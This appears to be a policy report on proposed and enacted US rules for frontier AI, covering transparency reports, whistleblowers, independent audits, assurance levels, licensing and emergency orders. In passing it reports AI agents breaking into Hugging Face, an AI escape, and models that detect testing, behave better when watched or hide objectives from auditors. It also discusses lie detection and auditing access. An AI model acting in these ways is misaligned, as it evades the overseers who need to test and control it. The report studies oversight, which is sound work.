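Developers must also publish some documents even if no incident has occurred. S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and every frontier developer to publish a transparency report covering a single model. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and the FRONTIER Act would apply it nationally.

Under the federal bill, a company's framework must explain at what point a model's abilities would pose a catastrophic risk, how the company tests for those abilities, and how the results affect its decision to release a model or use it internally. The framework must also cover outside assessments, incident response and the security of model weights. A company that makes a significant change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

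The transparency report is due when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model. Much of it is basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The more useful part lists each assessment of catastrophic risk made under the framework, with its results. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so they could leave that part almost empty and still comply with the bill.

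The transparency report is due only when a model is released, so the public may learn nothing about a model that a company uses only internally. S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to send the government a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the summary goes to the emergency office that also receives incident reports.

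Critics object that these documents are vague, and the laws give companies a reason to keep them so. A developer must follow its own framework, so a precise promise creates legal risk that a promise to take "appropriate" measures mostly avoids. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan confirms that frameworks would have to meet these requirements. How much this helps depends on whether they specify particular tests and thresholds or merely repeat the headings in the bill.

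A ban on false statements also gives the documents some value, but the ban in the federal FRONTIER Act is weaker than the one in California's S.B. 53. S.B. 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The federal bill's ban covers only transparency reports, and only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. Lying to officials in an incident report would usually be a crime under general federal law, so the main gap is false statements to the public in companies' frameworks. A simple amendment could extend the ban to every document the bill requires.

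Companies worry more that a detailed report could reveal a training method to a competitor or a security weakness to a thief. Both laws therefore let a developer remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed and keeps the removed text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so an official could check whether the developer had labelled an embarrassing test result a trade secret.

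That arrangement would put several companies' secrets in one government office. The bill limits access to incident and risk reports to staff with a specific need to see them, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive them, which could spread them across dozens of offices. California exempts its reports from the state's public records law. Collecting less information is the surest way to protect it. McKernon and colleagues want their register to be confidential and secure, but it would describe how each company protects its models, which would help anyone planning to steal one. The FRONTIER Act's register contains nothing comparable.

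### Protecting employees who speak up

All these documents come from the company, and its employees may know things that it has left out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter pointing out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

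S.B. 53 partly fixes this by protecting an employee who reasonably believes that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and contracts cannot forbid these disclosures. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the employee every month on their response.

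The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee need only show that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate why this matters with the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. However, her objections involved child safety, so S.B. 53 would probably not have covered them.

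S.B. 53 protects a laboratory's employees only if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer on another team learned of Monday's escape and told the attorney general, the engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. But S.B. 53 did not require the company to report the escape, so the company would not have broken the law by keeping quiet about it, and the engineer might have no protection.

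The federal bill has moved backwards on whistleblower protection. The June draft from the Office of Jay Obernolte, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), included a section against retaliation, and the Office of Lori Trahan, in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), promised to raise leading state protections to a national standard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the draft protected employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws. California and Illinois went further by requiring companies to tell employees about their rights and give them an anonymous channel. But according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary on the bill, the draft covered the whole industry and employees could not sign away their rights.

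The July text dropped the whistleblower section. An employee could still report an incident as a member of the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the company firing them for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation of the bill. That is largely right, because the public channel accepts only reports of critical safety incidents, and a company can break its safety framework without causing one.

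Restoring the June section should be among the easier requests for campaigners, since both sponsors have already endorsed it. Another option is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in 2025. It would also protect employees who warn of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, even if no law was broken, and those who won their case could get their job back with double back pay. Whistleblower protection can also pass separately from heavier rules. Connecticut's new law, as Tam describes in *United States* (2026), concentrates on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, and does not impose California's wider duties.

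### What happened to the federal reporting rule of 2023

The US briefly required some AI companies to report to the federal government. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The requirement applied to companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

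These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who owned the model weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report as well. Officials could therefore learn about a model before its training began, which neither S.B. 53 nor the FRONTIER Act's register would ensure.

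The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting information, whereas the FRONTIER Act's register would take at least a year. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the collection permanent. Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

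An executive order can therefore get information to officials quickly, but the next president can cancel it with a signature. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because the department would normally have had to propose its repeal, take public comments and defend its reasons in court. The regulation might itself have been challenged in court, since critics argued that Congress had not intended the Defense Production Act for routine oversight of AI. Campaigners with a sympathetic president could still use an order to get reporting started, provided they press the agency to finish the regulation before the next election and keep working on a statute.

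## Independent audits

Most of what officials learn from registers, safety frameworks and incident reports comes from the developer. An independent audit brings in outsiders to check that information. The idea had wide support by December 2026. Illinois had passed an audit law, all three major federal bills provided for outside assessment, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire auditors. But "audit" can mean several kinds of examination, and campaigners who don't say which kind they want may get the least useful one.

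### Compliance, adequacy and capability

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether that framework is good enough to control the risks. In a model evaluation, testers find out what a particular model can do.

A company could pass a compliance audit every year while selling a dangerous product. Suppose its framework promises to ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons, and to release the model if it gives fewer than five dangerous answers. The company runs the test, counts three dangerous answers and releases the model. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong. An adequacy assessor might object that 50 questions reveal little about what a determined user could learn over several weeks. A model evaluator who spent that long testing the model might discover that it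 can help someone build a weapon.

Compliance audits are the easiest to enforce, because the auditor only has to compare a company's records with its written promises. They are also the easiest to pass, because vague promises leave the auditor little to check. The FRONTIER Act tries to solve this by adding a second assessment for the biggest companies. Every large developer would have a compliance audit each year. A very large one would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor, to judge continuously whether its safeguards are adequate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, favours this approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon go out of date.

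The bill's test for a developer's precautions is odd, though. They are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and two competent assessors could easily disagree. A developer could also justify more risk by promising more benefits. Campaigners could instead ask for a limit on the risk itself.

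CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already evaluate models fairly often. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the industry's view, says that outsiders can add expertise and confidence but that their work does not replace a developer's own safety processes. That is fair, because outsiders are usually involved only briefly, while developers make safety decisions every day.

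### How an audit works

The most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers is a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues. It proposes that auditors with access to confidential information verify companies' safety and security claims and measure their practices against outside standards. Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

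Current practice falls well short of that. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as the only outside investigation of the breach.

An audit begins with an agreement on its scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions. They could widen the scope if they found something unexpected, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

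Next, the company gives the auditors access, which, depending on the audit, might include a model's inner workings, training methods, governance records, staff interviews, and figures showing how the company divides its computing power between projects. Some of this material would be valuable to a competitor or a spy, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive parts to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Another option is to have an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to hand over, though the auditors would then need to trust that system. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) drew on 39 experts to produce a matrix that matches types of access with the risks they create. At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the main model involved in the breach.

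When auditors gather evidence, Brundage and colleagues want them to choose their own tests and measures instead of confirming the company's, and to protect the criteria so that nobody can train a model to pass. Good records matter as much as good tests. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. If a manager decided in March to skip a safety test, a memo written for the auditors in November is poor evidence of why. A law could require companies to record such decisions when they make them.

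The auditors' report should state its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and how much confidence readers can place in it. The company can correct factual errors before the report is final but should not influence the conclusions. The board and executives receive the full version, as do regulators in some cases, and everyone else sees a summary or a redacted copy. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from its investigators' report, which could cover almost all of their findings.

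Finally, the company should correct the faults and the auditors should check that it has done so. Even a clean report soon goes out of date, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would run between reviews.

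### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons. The paper recommends that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon.

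Even under the more demanding of those recommendations, a company could mislead its auditors. If a law requires an audit without specifying a level, a developer could comply at the lowest level indefinitely. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum level and letting a regulator raise it as methods improve. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research into the higher levels and early pilots of them.

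### Why seeing a model's outputs is not enough

Auditors with the least intrusive kind of access can only type in questions and read the answers, as customers do. They can discover that a model gives dangerous advice, but not how well the company guards its model weights or whether anyone ignored a warning before release. They also learn nothing about models that the company uses only internally.

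Outputs can mislead auditors even about the model itself, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not. Apollo Research (2026) argues that, without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from such access, but the experiment supports its argument.

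The harder question is how much access an auditor needs, and whether anything else can make up for a lack of it. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and gave them varying amounts of three resources: access, data and computation. Access started with the model's outputs and extended inwards through its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculations. Data meant the number of queries the auditor could make, and computation was measured by the size of the probe.

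| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Size of the probe | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | Data and computation |
| Detect when a developer has substituted a false answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
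| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Access to a first hidden layer |

The first task measures a fairness gap:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a lending model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, the gap is 15 percentage points. An auditor who saw decisions on 50 random applicants from each group would typically be off by about 10 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the typical error falls to about 1 point. More data therefore helps greatly with this kind of estimate, while access to the model's internals adds less.

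Access mattered far more in the second task, where the auditor had to catch a dishonest developer who sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. A lender could hide discrimination this way by answering a woman's test application with the model's decision on a similar man's. Access to early hidden layers helped the most, probably because they are closest to the input and so reveal what the model actually received.

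For lie detection, giving the auditor access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to further layers added little. When the probes were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, deeper access did not always help, although using a larger probe did. Goyal and colleagues also mention earlier research in which lie detectors that used a model's internals were only slightly better than those that did not.

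Auditors and companies could use these results when negotiating access. If a company refuses to reveal a model's hidden layers, an auditor studying discrimination could accept many more queries instead, but an auditor looking for tampering should not. However, most of the models tested were tiny, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, which no real auditor does. Better audit methods might also achieve more with the same resources. The experiments did not cover logs, documents or interviews, which matter most when the auditor is examining the company.

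Laws should therefore base access on the purpose of the audit. MINT notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, but "adequate" is open to dispute. The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it would let a verification organisation see a developer's unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time.

### Who does the auditing, and who pays

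| Arrangement | Status | Who examines the company | What they judge | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Proposed | An independent auditor | Compliance | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Proposed | A licensed verification organisation that the developer retains | Adequacy | Continuous |
| Illinois's S.B. 315 | Law | An independent auditor that the developer retains | Compliance | Every year from January 2028 |
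| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models, against government standards | Before internal or external deployment |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An external auditor that the company hires | Whether the company's controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for results |

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must undergo the audits and publish a summary of each one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, which Latham & Watkins put at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The delay gives auditors time to prepare, but several generations of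 models may be released before anyone checks a company's compliance. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new audit duties, but the November revision would let stronger ones stand.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could choose its verification organisation from those holding a licence. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The organisation could subcontract specialised work but would remain responsible for all of it. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue an emergency order. The MONITOR Act also relies on verification organisations, according to Hashim and colleagues.

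Fathom, a group that promotes this model, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition may not improve the quality of audits, however, because the customers are the developers, and some of them may prefer a quick and lenient assessor. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That would prevent companies from paying for a favourable result, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

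The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by placing government evaluators inside companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, officials might examine them faster and more independently than private firms could in a market that doesn't yet exist. The sponsors invited comments on the text in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), so outsiders can still try to influence who these evaluators are and what they may see.

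However, government evaluators also have conflicts of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every official body able to test frontier models sits within the executive branch, which has no incentive to look for hidden bias in its own favour. The results are also classified. One solution is to place independent staff inside companies. Leicht wants a third-party organisation to keep a few people there permanently, reading logs and internal messages and asking to speak to executives. Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to train a model, long before release. Common Dreams reported that Dario Amodei's November outline for legislation also includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators may become too friendly with the people they work beside, so it would be wise to move them between companies every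 year or two.

The White House Accord of 29 September is the least demanding for companies. In the one-page document, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promise four layers of protection. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists them as internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor to assess whether they operate properly, and an independent board committee to receive reports. The companies choose the controls, so the auditor's job is closer to checking compliance with them than to judging whether they are adequate.

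The Accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters reported that they will only "aim" to hold the board committee meeting by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

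Two weeks before the Accord, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen told the Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Accord doesn't fully meet either condition, but it still helps campaigners, because once the leading companies have hired auditors, they will find it hard to argue that a law requiring them to do so is unworkable.

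### Weaknesses and possible remedies

The most familiar objection is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. One remedy is rotation, which requires a company to change auditors after a fixed period. The auditor then has less to lose by being strict, and knows that a successor will soon review the same records. EU law makes most listed companies change their financial auditors after ten years, with some extensions, but two or three years would make more sense for frontier AI.

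Pooled fees address the problem more directly. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and a regulator would assign the auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a version of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of the fund alone. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about catastrophic risk. Even so, this evidence is stronger than the evidence for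 most AI audit proposals.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and impose a waiting period on anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board the US created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors. The FRONTIER Act contains a weaker check. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for verification organisations and their independence from the AI industry. These reports could expose a problem, but to fix it Congress would have to pass another law or put pressure on the Under Secretary.

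Auditor rotation and waiting periods for former developer staff worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. If only three firms can competently audit a frontier developer, rotation only moves the work among them. A long waiting period would also exclude many of the most knowledgeable people, because they have recently left a developer.

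An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create the missing profession of AI auditors by guaranteeing them work, and that insurers might later rely on their findings. This is plausible, but training people takes time. Meanwhile, audit firms could form consortia or subcontract work they can't do themselves, and a law could make developers supply the computing power that a thorough audit needs. California made a start on checking auditors' quality in October, with new laws that create a process for validating them. The shortage is also easier to manage because few companies need a frontier audit. It justifies phasing in the most demanding audits and using government evaluators at first, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

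Secrecy is easier to deal with. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a redacted version of their compliance audit and send it to the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in. Trahan's summary lists no similar duty to publish a verification organisation's judgement of adequacy, which would interest the public more. None of the Accord's four layers includes publication. Campaigners could ask for a short public statement of each audit's scope, assurance level and conclusion. This would reveal few secrets and let the public see when a company had received a bad report.

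Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), says that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if an audit shows that it has not, the attorney general could seek daily fines. An imminent catastrophic risk could lead to an emergency order. The Act is weaker between these two cases, when an assessor finds that a company's safeguards are poor but disaster is not imminent.

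Requiring developers to correct the problems auditors find would fill that gap. A developer could have 30 days to accept or contest each finding in writing, and a deadline for fixing those it accepts. The auditor would confirm each repair, and the regulator would rule on disputes and be told of overdue responses and repairs. This requirement would add little paperwork, and it would make it much harder for a company that ignored a warning to claim after an accident that it hadn't known of the problem.

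Bogen also co-wrote a September paper warning that audits could become "regulatory moats", meaning costs that established companies can bear and new rivals cannot. Thresholds based on size reduce that danger. It is harder to answer the paper's other objection, that most of the industry's audit proposals concern catastrophic risk and so may miss harms to civil rights. For example, the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe would not cover a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants.

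Widening the frontier audit to include discrimination might not help much, because the effect of a biased model depends on how an employer or bank uses it. Separate audits of those uses would be more informative. They might be easier to obtain too, since Goyal and colleagues found that fairness audits depend more on data than on access to a model's internals. Civil rights groups could therefore ask for the right to send a model thousands of test applications without first winning the dispute over trade secrets.

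## Licences, approval before release and emergency orders

An auditor can conclude that a model is dangerous and still have no power to keep it off the market. Several proposals would give an official that power, whether by licensing developers, approving each model before release, or ordering a company to stop a model that people already use. These measures are very different, but politicians tend to call all of them licensing.

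| Power | Who must prove the case | What they must prove | If the official is late | AI proposal | Established equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a developer | The company | That it is fit to build or sell AI | A new company waits; an existing one can usually carry on while its renewal is pending | Jayapal's charter | Bank charter |
| Approval of a model | Usually the developer | That the model meets a safety standard | The model waits, unless the law treats silence as approval | MONITOR Act | Approval of a new medicine |
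| Emergency order | The government | That the model poses an imminent severe risk | The model stays in use | FRONTIER Act | Grounding an aircraft |

### Burden of proof and the cost of delay

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with a new model. Suppose testers spend a month trying to get a model to design a dangerous virus. They fail, but suspect that a more skilled team would succeed. The model stays off the market if the developer has to show that it is safe, but can be released if the government has to show that it is dangerous.

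Deadlines can matter just as much. Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new medicine if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and since then companies have needed FDA approval before selling a new medicine.

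The FDA lets a company start testing a medicine on people 30 days after filing its plans, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. An AI law could copy this arrangement by letting a developer start a trial with a few hundred selected users if the regulator didn't object in time, while requiring explicit approval for a public release.

Some bills give the regulator a deadline. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The agency would have full access to the model and would check whether it could launch a cyberattack or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. A bill like this has to specify what happens if the agency misses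 the deadline. Under automatic approval, an understaffed agency may let models through unreviewed, while automatic refusal would let officials block a model without giving a reason. A compromise would be to keep the release on hold but let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

Jayapal's plan would license AI developers through charters. A company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, while smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, Broadband Breakfast reports. Each charter would need renewal after ten years. That is too long to rely on a company's good record, so the plan also requires quarterly safety certifications, which executives would sign under penalty of perjury, and federal approval of high-risk systems before release.

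Having Congress charter the largest companies is the weakest part of the plan. Lawmakers could refuse a charter for any reason, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby them for one. When a federal agency is slow to renew a licence, administrative law normally keeps the old one in force, provided the holder applied on time. That rule does not apply to Congress, so unless the final bill dealt with delays, a company could lose its right to operate because Congress was too busy to renew its charter.

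### From the 2023 framework to the bills of 2026

OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a US AI law that September.

A framework from Senator Blumenthal's office proposed an independent body to oversee companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

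These conditions apply mainly to the company's procedures. A developer could run a testing programme, find that a model was dangerous and release it anyway without clearly breaking any of them. The framework was only an outline, and it set no safety standard for models and no deadline for the oversight body. A call for "licensing" can leave even these points undecided.

Washington then turned against regulation. The White House spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, as Bullock noted in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), but its statements and actions changed markedly after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe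 models* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would create a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, as Hashim and colleagues explain. A news release carried by Targeted News Service announced the bill on 3 December as part of a larger package.

Schiff had made the case for binding rules in October. Companies and countries all face pressure to build faster than their competitors, so anyone who slows down for safety risks falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. This is a good argument for a requirement that applies to every leading developer, which could be either a licence or a binding safety standard with heavy fines. Approval before release allows a check before the harm occurs. That matters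 most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall them once people have downloaded copies.

An approval requirement that applies only at release does not cover internal use, so it would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would also test models before internal deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. To match that promise, the final text would have to put the burden of proof on the developer, because a power to block alone would leave the Secretary to prove that a model is dangerous.

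The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. Most measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, routine testing might not start until September 2028. If the largest training runs doubled every six months, as Ansari estimated, they would be eight times bigger by then. In the meantime, officials could stop a model but would lack the test results they need to decide when to do so. Campaigners could ask for temporary standards based on the tests that CAISI already runs, since companies would not need 18 months to prepare for those.

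The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July text, a developer could release a model without prior approval, and the government would need a reason to stop it.

### How the Trump administration came to control releases

While Congress debated licensing, the Trump administration began doing something close to it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes how. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order disclaiming compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models.

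On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. In early August, officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, but did not publish it.

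The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI said only that it was complying with a request, so whether it felt compelled is partly a matter of inference. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and its statements show that officials influenced both who got the model and when. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

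Its stronger complaint is about secrecy. Developers can't tell what they have to prove or how long a decision should take, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over its attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk", so suspicion of favouritism was inevitable. The Center imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, while refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that this happened, but the public couldn't find out if it did.

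Export law was also poorly suited to this purpose, because it governs what a company may supply to foreigners and was not written to decide whether a model is safe for Americans. Ted Lieu made this point when promoting his AI Kill Switch Act, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian report. The report adds that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the company wanted more government involvement and the ability to brake.

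The Center for American Progress would keep the power to restrict models but wants Congress to make it temporary and explicit, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would meet most of those conditions.

### An emergency order, day by day

Suppose a very large developer uses its own model, Larch, internally to write software. The developer's verification organisation discovers that Larch can break into the control systems of power stations, and that the company's safeguards don't reliably prevent this. On Monday, the organisation concludes that Larch poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, by Thursday. The 72 hours start only when the organisation reaches its conclusion,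 which could take a hesitant assessor weeks.

The Secretary can act without a referral, and doesn't have to act on one. To issue a provisional order, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too urgent, as long as the order comes with written reasons. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.

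| Days after the developer receives the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision on a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires, unless it has already ended |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires, unless the Secretary renews it |

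The order could stop short of a full shutdown by barring Larch from the internet but letting engineers use it on isolated machines. It would also apply to modified versions of Larch, and to new models trained largely on its outputs after the order took effect. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it would not apply to thieves who had already copied the weights.

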